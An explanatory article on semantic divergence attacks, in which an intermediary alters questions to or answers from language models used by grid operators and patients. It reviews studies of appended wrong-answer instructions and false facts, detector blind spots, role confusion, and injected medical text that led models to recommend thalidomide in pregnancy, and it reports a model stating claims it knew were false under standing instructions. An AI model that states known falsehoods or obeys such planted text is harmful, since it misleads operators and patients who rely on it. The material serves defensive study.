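# Semantic divergence attacks on language-model interfaces used by operators

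## What a semantic divergence attack is

In a semantic divergence attack, an attacker changes a person's question on its way to a language model, or changes the model's answer on its way back, so that what the person reads differs in meaning from a true answer to the question they asked. The model itself may work perfectly. The term comes from power engineering. *Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lists it as one of four threats that language models could bring to the running of electricity grids. The idea applies to operators in the broad sense, meaning anyone who uses a model's answers to run a system or make a consequential decision, such as a grid dispatcher, a clinician or an IT engineer.

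### From keyboard to screen

Staff in a transmission control room keep electricity supply equal to demand from minute to minute, using displays, alarm lists, databases and written procedures. Some now also use language-model assistants, which take a question typed in ordinary words, find the figures or documents, and write a reply. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, chose planned maintenance for its pilot. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan give a sample query in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*: "Show maintenance request that could limit Path 66 tomorrow" (Path 66 is a transmission corridor between California and Oregon). The operator decides what to do with the assistant's advice, so an attacker who wants to affect the grid through the assistant has to mislead the operator.

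A question passes through several programs before an answer comes back. Suppose the operator asks for the present load, the total demand on the grid in megawatts. The interface, a panel in a dashboard or a browser, adds the application's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation to the question. If the model runs at an outside provider, the message may then go through a relay, an authorised service between the application and the provider that can read and change what it forwards. A semantic cache may also store earlier questions and answers and return an old answer when a new question looks similar enough, which avoids running the model again. If the cache holds nothing suitable, the text reaches the model.

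The model has no load data of its own and has to fetch it. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes how an assistant for a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network does this. The model picks one of nine approved tools and fills in its arguments, such as which measurement and which hours. A separate program checks the request, runs it against the measurement database or a power-flow simulation, and returns a short summary of the result to the model. The model writes its reply from the summary, and the reply goes back to the operator's display.

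A third party could attack at almost any of these points, though what they could do differs at each. A malicious browser extension can rewrite the question as it leaves the interface and, if it can edit the page, the answer as it arrives. A hijacked relay handles traffic in both directions. Someone who plants an entry in a shared cache determines what a later operator reads without touching the operator's question. At the data source, an intruder can falsify measurements or leave text that the model mistakes for an instruction. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists the places in a control centre where such text could appear: an equipment description, a vendor's document, a ticket, a note on an alarm, or a compromised record in the retrieval system.

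Some attackers can change the user's question but not the model's reply. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) study what they call man-in-the-middle attacks on language models, with examples that include malicious browser extensions and poisoned documents in a retrieval system. In most of their examples, the compromised component handles the user's text before the model does, and the attacker cannot see the reply. They argue that even an attacker who could edit the reply would do better to edit the question, because an edited reply may clash in style with the rest of the conversation. If the question is edited instead, the trusted model writes the falsehood itself, in its usual style.

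A security assessment that inspects only the model therefore covers only a small part of the path. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, defines a language-model system to include the user interface, the programming interfaces, the databases and the modules that process input and output, and includes weaknesses in any of these in the assessment.

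### The definition and the argument for it

Ruan and colleagues describe two routes: the attacker can alter the model's input, changing the meaning of the query to elicit an irrelevant or misleading answer, or alter the output directly. Either way, the operator receives wrong information and may act on it. The other three threats on their list are theft of operational information through the model, damage to the model's performance, and denial of service, in which a flood of requests makes the model unusable. Damage to performance is the most similar of the three, but there the attacker corrupts the training data or the model's internal parameters, which makes the model worse for everybody. A semantic divergence attack doesn't change the parameters and can target a single operator and a single question.

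The whole treatment takes three paragraphs. The journal version, Ruan, Liang and colleagues (2024), fills four pages of *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid*, and its argument is based on openness. A power company gives many departments access to one model to coordinate their work. The many connected terminals create many interfaces, and an attacker may find some of them exposed and use them to launch the attack. The article reports no tests of altered queries on a model and no observations of operators, and its conclusion calls for empirical validation through real-world testing. The recommended defenses are equally general. They consist of monitoring and protecting the model's inputs and outputs and validating data strictly.

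The last step of that argument has a gap. Someone who gains access to an exposed interface can query the model, which is enough to steal operational information, but that access does not let them change what a dispatcher at another desk asks or reads. To do that, they need a position on that dispatcher's path to the model, either at the dispatcher's terminal or in a component that several operators share, such as a relay or a cache. A control room with hundreds of open terminals could therefore be much less exposed to this attack than one with a handful of terminals behind a badly guarded relay. The number of interfaces is a poor measure of the risk, and the number of components that can rewrite someone else's messages is a better one.

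Fastowski and colleagues also start from that position on the path, but they give a stricter test of success. They count an attack as successful when the altered question leads the model to an answer that is wrong for the *original* question, and they include only questions that the model answers correctly without interference. Without this second condition, an attacker would get credit for mistakes the model would have made anyway.

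The evidence in the power-systems literature has hardly changed since 2023. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Securing Power Systems against Vulnerabilities Introduced by Large Language Models*, restate both routes and repeat the original example, but test neither route. Their experiments concern predicting software vulnerabilities and detecting anomalies in industrial sensor data. The experiments relevant to the attack come from factual question answering, medical advice, shared caches, API relays and IT operations.

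The phrase "semantic divergence" also has an unrelated use in semantic communication, a technique in which the sender transmits a compact representation of meaning instead of the full message. The sender and receiver rely on shared background knowledge. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, a 2026 survey, uses the phrase for cases where their copies of that knowledge stop matching and they interpret the same transmission differently. The message arrives intact in those cases, whereas an attack on an operator changes the message or replaces it.

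### Four requirements

Some notation helps here. Let *q* be the intended question, the one the operator asked, and *q′* the received question, the one that reached the model. Let *a* be the produced answer, which the model wrote, and *a′* the displayed answer, which the operator sees. The path is then

*q → q′ → a → a′*

and the two routes are easy to place: the first makes *q′* differ from *q*, and the second makes *a′* differ from *a*.

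The operator wants *a′* to be a true answer to *q*. Four conditions together guarantee it:

1. The question is unchanged: *q′* means the same as *q*.
2. The answer is unchanged: *a′* means the same as *a*.
3. The answer is bound to the question: the model wrote *a* in reply to *q′*, in this exchange and at this time.
4. The content is true: *a* is a true answer to the question for which the model wrote it.

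The guarantee follows by substitution. If the content is true, *a* correctly answers the question the model wrote it for. Binding ensures that this question is *q′*, asked just now. Since *q′* means the same as *q*, *a* is also a true answer to *q*. The text on the screen, *a′*, means the same as *a*, so it is a true answer to *q* as well.

The inference needs all four requirements, and each can fail while the other three hold. If a hijacked relay deletes the word "not" from a warning about a circuit breaker, the question arrived intact and the model's reply was right, but the answer changed afterwards. Binding failures are less obvious. Two dispatchers might ask at the same moment how heavily a line is loaded, one about line A and the other about line B. Both questions arrive intact, the model answers both correctly, and nobody alters the text, but the system delivers each answer to the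 wrong desk. If the reply reads "62% of its rating", neither dispatcher can tell. Binding also fails when the system answers a question at two in the afternoon with its reply to an identical question from nine that morning. Truth fails when an attacker falsifies the sensor readings (power engineers call this false data injection), which puts a false answer on the screen even though the other three requirements are met.

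The requirements are separate, so they need separate checks. A digital signature from the model's provider can show that the text on the screen is the text the model wrote. Such evidence of where an answer came from is called provenance. But the signature would be just as valid on a correct reply to the wrong question, or on a reply based on false readings.

The screen can show a true answer even when one of the conditions is broken. Yesterday's load might equal today's, or an attacker's edit might turn a wrong figure into the right one. The operator would then be right by luck and have no way of knowing it.

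"Unchanged" here means unchanged in meaning. Identical text would be far easier to check for, but assistants rewrite questions as part of their normal work. Akhtar, Rafy and Srivastava (2026), in *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System*, built a tool that turns an operator's question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. They tried 20 questions. All 20 queries were valid SQL, used only approved tables and ran without error. Nineteen fetched the measurement, place, time window or total that the question called for, and one fetched something else. No attacker was involved, but from outside that failure looks the same as a semantic divergence attack, because a valid query ran without error and returned real data that answered a different question. Twenty questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that the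 usual technical checks can all pass when the meaning has changed. A mismatch between question and answer is evidence of a fault, but not necessarily of an intruder.

### "Real-time load" and "historical load"

Ruan and colleagues give only one example, in which an attacker manipulates a query about "real-time load" so that it returns "historical load". They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. The load is 41,200 MW now and was 37,900 MW at the same hour yesterday. Committed capacity, the output that the power stations now running can deliver, is 41,500 MW. An operator deciding whether to start another station asks the assistant for the real-time load.

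The true margin is 41,500 − 41,200 = 300 MW, which is less than the output of a single large generating unit, so the loss of one unit could leave the grid short. With the altered question, the assistant replies "37,900 MW", and the operator calculates a margin of 41,500 − 37,900 = 3,600 MW, twelve times the true one. That margin would cover the loss of three 1,000 MW units, so the operator would see no reason to start anything.

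Everything on the path worked correctly after the one substitution. The model received a question about yesterday's load and answered it correctly from the company's own database, and the display showed that answer unchanged. The reply would pass a check that the figure exists in the database, a check that the reply came from the genuine model and, because 37,900 MW is an ordinary load, a plausibility check. Comparing *q′* with *q* would catch the fault, as would a reply that carries its own labels. In the assistant that Mylonas and colleagues describe, every figure in the results appears on the screen with its variable, unit, time and the tool call that produced it, so yesterday's date would stand next to the 37,900. The attack would then succeed only if the operator overlooked the date or the attacker had a second foothold from which to change the display.

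An attacker using the second route can put the same number on the screen by leaving the question alone and changing "41,200" to "37,900" in the reply. The two attacks look identical to the operator, but they affect the model's log differently. The first leaves a question in the log that nobody at the desk asked. After the second, the log contains the operator's real question and the model's real answer, so an investigator who reads only the log will conclude that the operator misread the answer.

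As it stands, the example would not fool a dispatcher, because load is already on the main display and is one of the most closely watched numbers in a control room. If the assistant replied 37,900 MW while the display read 41,200 MW, the operator would think the assistant was broken and go by the display.

But people install assistants to get information they can't just read off a wall display. The California assistant, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, draws on historical outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, none of which has a standing display. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the US national laboratory NLR, lists uses for the lab's own assistant, eGridGPT, that include reducing the number of displays, running outage studies of 1,000 scenarios in half an hour, and handling floods of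 1,000 alarms an hour. An operator who needs a summary because there are too many alarms to read has nothing to compare the summary with.

Results from Akhtar and colleagues show how little an attacker would have to change in such a case. Their tool examined a simulated feeder, a local distribution line, on which the voltage at one point kept dropping below its limit. When asked how long the problem lasted, the tool worked from 1,125 records outside the limit. When asked which point had the most violations, it reported 621 events at that same point. Both figures describe the same undervoltage, but the first counts every one-second sample on every phase, while the second groups the samples into events. Replacing "records" with "events" in a question would reduce the number in the answer by almost half, yet the answer would still be correct, and a glance at a wall display would not reveal the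 change.

Answers that report an absence are even harder to check. The California assistant is meant to return references to particular past requests and procedures, which an operator can open and read. Suppose an attacker changes "tomorrow" to "today" in the query about Path 66, and nothing is listed for today. The assistant replies that no request affects the path. The operator has no reference to open and would have to do the whole search by hand to verify the answer, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) anticipated the general problem in *Not what you've signed up for*, where they described language models as an easily manipulated layer between users and information. They thought the risk was greatest where the information is hard to verify, as with large documents or text in a foreign language.

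### Hallucination, jailbreaking and prompt injection

Three better-known terms overlap with this one, and published work uses the terms loosely. Moia and colleagues note that writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Hard cases are more useful to examine because the clear ones are easy to sort.

A model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. Usually nobody has tampered with anything, as when a dispatcher asks for the procedure on a transformer fault and the model cites one that does not exist. The case is harder to classify when an attacker provokes the hallucination by rewording the question while keeping its meaning. *SECA* (2025) describes a method that searches for rewordings that elicit a false answer. Each rewording must be judged equivalent to the original by a second language model and must read coherently to a person. The result is both a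 hallucination, which is what the model did, and a semantic divergence attack, which is what somebody did to the operator. Such an attack also fits awkwardly with the requirement that the question be unchanged, because only the wording has changed. A monitor that compares meanings would let the reworded question through, while one that compares characters would stop it along with every harmless paraphrase.

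A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to drop restrictions its developer or owner has placed on it. Usually the person typing the prompt wants this. For example, an engineer might use a role-play scenario to extract alarm settings that the company told the assistant to withhold. This breaks the rules, but there is no divergence, because the engineer gets a true answer to the question they asked. If a browser extension adds the same role-play text to a colleague's innocent question, and the assistant then quotes a withdrawn procedure despite its rule to quote only those in force, the colleague is the victim. Fastowski and colleagues make the same distinction. In their scenario, the user is benign and wants the facts, and the attacker is an intermediary.

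Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instruction. It can be used to carry out a semantic divergence attack, but either can occur without the other. An injected instruction might make the assistant send the conversation to an outsider while the operator still gets a correct answer. Conversely, the load example substitutes an adjective without giving the model any instruction, and an attacker who edits the reply after the model has finished does not change the input at all. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines injection as the user's query *x* joined with extra text *δ*, and treats various jailbreak techniques as special cases. Swapping a word adds no *δ*, so a filter built to find added instructions would not detect the one example that Ruan and colleagues gave.

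The hardest case is what Greshake and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants an instruction in material that the model will later retrieve. Suppose a maintenance ticket contains a sentence telling the assistant to leave one substation out of its lists. The dispatcher's question reaches the model word for word, but the list comes back one substation short. Whether the question changed depends on what counts as the question, and the definition by Ruan and colleagues does not settle this. They describe altering the model's "input data" and then gloss this as the semantics of the query, but a model's input includes more than the query. It is more useful to define the received question, *q′*, as everything the model took as its task. The ticket then altered *q′*, so this is a semantic divergence attack by the first route. If the ticket had only given a wrong date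 for the work, the content would have been false but the task would have stayed the same. An investigator can tell these two cases apart, but the model may not be able to, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

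## Text added to a factual question on its way to the model

An attacker can tamper with a question by adding a sentence before or after it, leaving the original wording intact. In a study first posted in November 2025, Fastowski and colleagues measured how often such additions make a model answer wrongly. They named their set of attacks χmera.

The attacker in their experiments is an intermediary that can only add text before or after the user's question. The reply takes another path, so the attacker never learns whether a given wording worked. Of the four requirements, the attacker interferes directly only with the first, that the question is unchanged. The answer reaches the screen exactly as the model wrote it, and it responds to the text the model received.

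An attack counts as successful if it turns a correct answer into any wrong one. That suits an attacker who only wants to spread confusion, but someone trying to stop a dispatcher from starting a power station needs a load figure that is too low. The success rates below are therefore upper limits for an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer.

### A wrong-answer instruction, a false fact and an unrelated fact

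One example question in the study is who won the Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes, and the correct answer is Barbara McClintock. In the simplest variant, α-χmera, the attacker appends a short instruction to answer wrongly, and in the published example the model then names Albert Einstein. The attacker doesn't need to know any genetics, because the same instruction fits every question. Developers train models to follow instructions in the user's text, and here that training conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

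β-χmera contains no instruction. The attacker puts a false statement in front of the question, in this case that Marie Curie received the prize, and the model replies "Marie Curie". People often give a model background information along with a question, and a model that makes good use of true background can make equally good use of false background. This variant takes more work, since the attacker has to find out the true answer in order to write a plausible false one. A search engine is enough for that.

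In γ-χmera, the added sentence is unrelated to the question. In the example, it says that Arthur Conan Doyle created Sherlock Holmes, and the model then credits the discovery to "Detective Konan". The idea is that irrelevant text can distract a model, although the attacker can't control the resulting answer.

Adding a false fact changes the meaning of the question the model receives, even if the question's wording arrives intact, because the message now attributes to the user a claim the user never made. A model that believes the claim because it seems to come from the user will answer incorrectly.

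### Results for seven models

Fastowski and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three public collections, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. GPT-4o wrote a sentence containing the correct answer to each question, and the researchers replaced that answer with a false one of the same type, producing 3,000 false statements. For example, they changed "Portugal" to "Spain" in "Angola gained independence from Portugal in 1975". For the unrelated variant, they used a statement from a different question. The models had no search tool or documents, so wrong answers could not be due to a failed search.

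Each model first answered the original questions at temperature zero, a setting that makes it give its most probable reply. The researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then sent each altered question ten times at the model's default temperature, which allows some randomness, and scored the most common reply. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the right answer. A standing instruction limited replies to one to three words.

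The wrong-answer instruction succeeded in about 55% of cases on average, the false fact in 43% and the unrelated fact in 26%. The highest rate was 85.3%, for GPT-4o-mini under the wrong-answer instruction. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024 and are well behind current systems. The table gives each model's attack success rate, averaged over the three question collections. It also includes a softened instruction that the researchers tested separately, which asks for an alternative answer without saying that it should be wrong.

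| Model | Wrong-answer instruction | Softened instruction | False fact | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 23% | 30% | 18% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 53% | 22% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 36% | 19% | 44% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 20% | 50% | 22% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 76% | 47% | 65% | 39% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50% | 19% | 70% | 30% |

The unrelated fact serves as a comparison for the false one. GPT-4o answered wrongly 17% of the time with either, so the false fact did no more harm than an unrelated one in the same position. LLaMA-3-8B did better with the false fact. Phi-3.5-mini answered wrongly 70% of the time with the false fact and 30% with the unrelated one, so the content of the sentence clearly mattered for that model.

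Some of the 26% for unrelated facts may not be caused by the attack. A model that only slightly favours the right answer will pass the screening at temperature zero but can fail when the researchers ask again with randomness switched on. Taking the most common of ten replies reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Asking the same questions ten times with nothing added would give a baseline rate to subtract, but the published accuracy tables don't include one.

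The three-word limit also helps the attacker. In a longer reply, the model might write that it was giving a wrong answer as instructed, which would expose the attack. An attacker could also add a length limit, but a dispatcher who normally gets a paragraph with sources would notice a two-word reply.

### Detecting an attack from the model's uncertainty

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. Fastowski and colleagues used these probabilities to build a detector. They computed three measures for each answer of *T* tokens, where *pₜ* is the probability of the token the model wrote at position *t*:

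- Token probability is the average of the *pₜ*.
- Perplexity is exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *pₜ*). It equals 1 when the model is completely certain and rises as certainty falls.
- Entropy also takes in the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each position the researchers took the ten most probable candidates, summed −*p* log *p* over them, and averaged the result over the answer.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, each with probability 0.9. Its average token probability is 0.90 and its perplexity is 1.11. If the second token's probability is 0.4 instead, the average falls to 0.65 and the perplexity rises to 1.67.

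The wrong-answer instruction raises entropy sharply. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's entropy rose from 0.09 without an attack to 0.88. This is probably because a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model looking for a wrong answer spreads its probability widely. The false fact raised GPT-4o's entropy only to 0.12, since the added sentence supplies a single name to repeat. Phi-3.5-mini, the model that false facts misled most often, became slightly more certain when it received one, with entropy falling from 0.21 to 0.19 on TriviaQA and from 0.35 to 0.26 on HotpotQA.

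For each language model, the researchers trained four random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. Three each distinguished normal answers from answers under one known variant. Their average AUC was 95% for the wrong-answer instruction, 87% for the false fact and 89% for the unrelated fact. The fourth covered all three variants, and its average AUC was 59%. Given one attacked answer and one normal answer, it would pick out the attacked one 59 times in 100, against 50 for a coin toss. Its average ranged from 52% for Phi-3.5-mini to 64% for GPT-4o.

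The 59% figure applies in practice, because a defender does not know in advance what an attacker will add. Fastowski and colleagues attribute the drop to the different levels of uncertainty that the three variants produce, which leave the classifier without a single pattern to learn. A company could run the three specialised detectors side by side, but each would add false alarms, and none has been trained to recognise a fourth kind of addition. The softened instruction shows how easily an attacker could find a fourth kind. It made LLaMA-2-13B answer wrongly 47% of the time, yet the model's entropy on TriviaQA was 0.11, lower than the 0.19 measured with no attack, so an alarm triggered by high uncertainty would miss those answers.

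The 95% figure also has a problem, which the researchers acknowledge. Because of the screening, the model had answered every unattacked question correctly, while the attacked examples were a mixture of right and wrong answers. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a classifier could score well by recognising wrong answers without detecting interference. One could test for this by adding unattacked questions that the model gets wrong and counting how many the classifier flags. A detector of wrong answers would still be useful in a control room, but its alerts would be poor evidence of an intruder. Its AUC would probably be lower than the published one on ordinary traffic, where mistakes are common even without an attack.

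### Whether obedience costs accuracy

Based on GPT-4o-mini's 85% result, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may make it less likely to stick to the facts, so that more helpful models become easier to corrupt. On this view, the two Mistral models resisted the wrong-answer instruction comparatively well because they were less inclined to follow instructions.

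The other models fit this explanation poorly. The attack succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o, the larger and more capable relative of GPT-4o-mini, which puts it between the two Mistral models at 36% and 45%. LLaMA-2-13B, the oldest of the seven, was the second most vulnerable at 76%, far above the newer LLaMA-3-8B. The results with the softened instruction don't fit well either. Each question has only one right answer, so a model that obeyed the softened instruction would still give a wrong one, and the most obedient models should still be the most vulnerable. Instead, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 85% to 23%, below the 31% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini's vulnerability seems to depend heavily on the wording.

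There is also some doubt about what the wrong-answer variant measures. The model received a request for a wrong answer and gave one, but it may have been able to give the correct answer, Barbara McClintock. A model that did give the correct answer would get credit for factual robustness even if it had merely failed to follow the instruction. The user gets the same false answer whether the model lacks the fact or follows an instruction to answer incorrectly. The difference matters to a defender because better factual knowledge may protect against the false-fact variant but does not stop a model from following such an instruction.

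Recent evidence suggests that developers can make a model less likely to follow some instructions while it still follows the rest. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that trained against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests. If following instructions well always meant following an attacker's instructions too, this training should have harmed the model in at least one of those ways.

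A milder version of the hypothesis remains possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one underlying model, reports results on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or from the application's standing instructions. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than other recent Claude models. When the standing instructions steered it toward such claims, it wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It identified the claims as false in its reasoning but wrote them anyway, partly because it judged them to be low-harm. A model can evidently identify a claim as false and still state it on instruction. Most χmera questions would also count as low-harm.

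### Resistance to inserted instructions in 2026

Mythos 5.1 will write falsehoods on request, but it very strongly resists instructions hidden in documents. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, tested the publicly available configuration, Fable 5.1, for Anthropic. It used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to get an agent to leak private data, destroy files, take over a system or make a payment. The success rate was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. It was highest when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, at 4.1% with fifteen attempts. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced upgraded versions of both models in November 2026.

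OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 8.5% after fifteen attempts on a nearly identical Gray Swan benchmark, down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies ran different safeguards during the tests, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking their models. In OpenAI's internal tests, which use its own automated attacker, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party content and 99.99% of attempts by a user to override the developer's instructions.

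Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the success rate of attacks on browser agents without extra safeguards had dropped from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Claude Opus 5. The 55% from χmera is therefore badly out of date as a guide to current models' general resistance to inserted instructions.

However, the attackers in these evaluations have different goals from those in χmera. Gray Swan's attackers need the agent to do something harmful that stands out from the user's task, such as sending a payment nobody requested. A χmera attacker needs only a sentence that answers the user's question incorrectly. The attacks also arrive by a different route, which matters more than the difference in goals.

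### When the added text has the user's authority

Models resist instructions in documents because developers train them on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that tells the model which one to obey in a conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a 2026 paper on failures of this ranking, puts the system prompt first, followed by the user, the conversation history and finally the output of tools:

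*system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool*.

An instruction hidden in an email reaches the model as tool output, which ranks below the user's request, so the model should ignore it. A χmera attacker adds a sentence to the user's own message, where it has the user's rank. In the study's setup, no higher-ranked instruction forbids a wrong answer, so a model that applies the hierarchy perfectly will do what the attacker asks.

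The names developers and researchers give these attacks obscure the problem. OpenAI uses "direct" injection for a user who tries to override the system or the developer, and "indirect" injection for malicious instructions in third-party content. Text slipped into an honest user's question fits neither definition, because the user isn't trying to override anything and the text doesn't look like third-party content. *AlignSentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, defines direct injection as an adversary manipulating the user's prompt itself, which covers χmera. A security team using this definition would conclude from the 99.99% resistance to "direct" attacks in OpenAI's test that its operators are safe from altered questions, but the test provides no evidence of that.

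Models do not always follow a label, even when it is correct. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models for signs of who they treat as the speaker, and found that text written in the style of a user registers as user text even when it is labeled as tool output. They also placed forged reasoning, written to resemble the model's own thoughts, in user prompts and tool outputs. This attack succeeded about 60% of the time against leading models that otherwise almost never failed. It was more likely to succeed the more a model confused the roles, and the researchers could measure this confusion before the model generated any tokens. OpenAI independently found the same type of attack. Its success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1, and training brought the rate below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still far above that model's 0.05% failure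 rate against direct injections from OpenAI's automated attacker.

Most published attacks of this sort involve some disguise. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) covers injected text that makes a model believe it has received a message from the user. A χmera attacker needs no disguise, because the interface or whatever sits behind it delivers the added sentence in the user's message, with a genuine user label. The closest parallel is *When Context Gets Root* (2026), which describes cases where the software around a model passes on low-ranking content at a higher rank. In those cases the model correctly reads roles that were already wrong when it received them, so training it to tell roles apart better can't fix the problem.

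Filters have the same limitation. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, but text inside the user's message does not come from a tool. Many detectors look for an instruction, which a user's message is supposed to contain. *AlignSentinel* describes a way to distinguish instructions that agree with the legitimate task, instructions that conflict with it, and text with no instruction. That might catch a demand for a wrong answer, since someone asking a sincere question is unlikely to want one. It is less promising against a false claim, which is not an instruction.

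The developer of a control-room assistant can restore some of the protection by stating in its standing instructions that users never want a deliberately false answer and that the assistant must report any message asking for one. The attacker's sentence would then conflict with a higher-ranking source, and OpenAI's 99.99% would become relevant evidence. The rule would be impractical for a general-purpose chatbot, since teachers ask for wrong answers when they write multiple-choice tests, but a dispatcher has no such need. It would do little against an attacker who changes "tomorrow" to "today", because the altered question is an ordinary one.

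A model's resistance to false facts depends less on the hierarchy than on what it has learned and how readily it gives way. GPT-4o resisted them far better than the smaller models did, which is a reason to expect today's models to resist more on well-known facts. But recent models still give way at times. According to Anthropic, when a user insists on something the model can otherwise identify as incorrect, Claude Opus 5 ends up agreeing more often than two other Claude models, though less often than the rest of the recent ones. Operational questions are also harder than trivia. A model's training data may mention Barbara McClintock thousands of times, but it doesn't include which lines are out of service this afternoon, so the model will resist a false statement about them only if it looks up the answer and relies on the database rather than the user's statement.

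A direct test would require little effort. Researchers could take the 3,000 χmera questions, put the same added sentence in the user's message in half the trials and in a retrieved document in the other half, and run both on a 2026 model with no limit on reply length. The difference between the two success rates would show how much of the resistance reported in the system cards depends on the attacker's text arriving with the right label.

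## Medical advice altered through the user's browser

Patients usually ask chatbots about treatment in a web browser, where malicious code can add text to the question. The model receives the added text as the patient's own words. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) tested what models then recommend. The simulated attacker wants a particular kind of harmful advice, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman. This is harder to achieve than the goal in χmera, where any wrong answer counted as a success.

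### Twelve simulated consultations

Each dialogue in the main experiment had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, the patient asked for treatment, and the model made its recommendation at turn 4. The patient then asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice. In half of the dialogues, a program added the attacker's text to the patient's request at turn 3, just before the model received it. The other half were controls with nothing added.

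The researchers wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times on each of three models, producing 108 dialogues with added text and 108 controls. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, lightweight general-purpose models of the kind clinics with few resources often use.

The added text took one of two forms. In seven scenarios, it built on what the patient had already said, so that the harmful recommendation looked like ordinary medical reasoning. This approach suits substances with weak but real evidence behind them, such as red ginseng, because they are less likely to trigger a model's safeguards. In the five most dangerous scenarios, the text cited nonexistent research, either a false meta-analysis or an extract from an invented guideline, and attributed it to a reputable source. Lee and colleagues used fabricated evidence in these scenarios because plausible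 context alone often failed with drugs that doctors must never give in pregnancy. Because the two forms appeared in different scenarios, the results can't show which is stronger.

The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with added text (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). The table groups the attacked dialogues by scenario type. The counts fit the study's list of scenarios if the ginseng row includes a pregnant patient with an infection.

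| Unsafe recommendation | Given at turn 4 | Still present at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng, for example for diabetes or during cancer treatment | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Oxycodone, an opioid, for cough, headache or dental pain | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Meperidine, another opioid, with an antidepressant that makes it toxic | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
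| All scenarios | 102 of 108 | 75 of 108 |

The attack failed six times, all with Claude 3 Haiku. The model refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, and its other three refusals concerned oxycodone. The study's abstract reports success in 33 of 36 "extremely high-harm" dialogues, but the study lists five scenarios at that level, or 45 dialogues. The counts for the two upper harm levels seem to have been swapped.

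Asking whether a treatment is safe, an obvious precaution for a patient, helped only a little. After the safety question at turn 5, the harmful advice was still present in 75 of 108 dialogues (69.4%). Claude 3 Haiku dropped the advice most often, but it remained in 14 of that model's 36 dialogues. The oxycodone figure of 18 in 36 attacked dialogues overstates the effect of the attack, because models that had received no added text also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at turn 6 in 10 of 36 controls. Subtracting the control figure leaves about 8 in 36 that the attack can account for.

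### The test on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on the flagship models of the same three companies. This time they simulated malicious browser code that inserted hidden instructions before the patient's first message and changed nothing else in the conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in 5 of 5 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4 of 5. No model recommended it in any of its five control runs.

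Claude 3 Haiku refused every time. Lee and colleagues then refined the text and moved it from the middle of the conversation to the start before testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. These changes may explain why Sonnet 4.5 complied, even though it is a much stronger model.

The attack also left visible traces. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to the injected material in their first reply, before the patient had asked for treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first mentioned it at turn 2 or 3. In the one run where Claude ended with safe advice, it began to use the injected material, then corrected itself. An attentive patient might wonder why the chatbot had brought up something she never mentioned, but the study included no patients or clinicians, so it does not show how many would.

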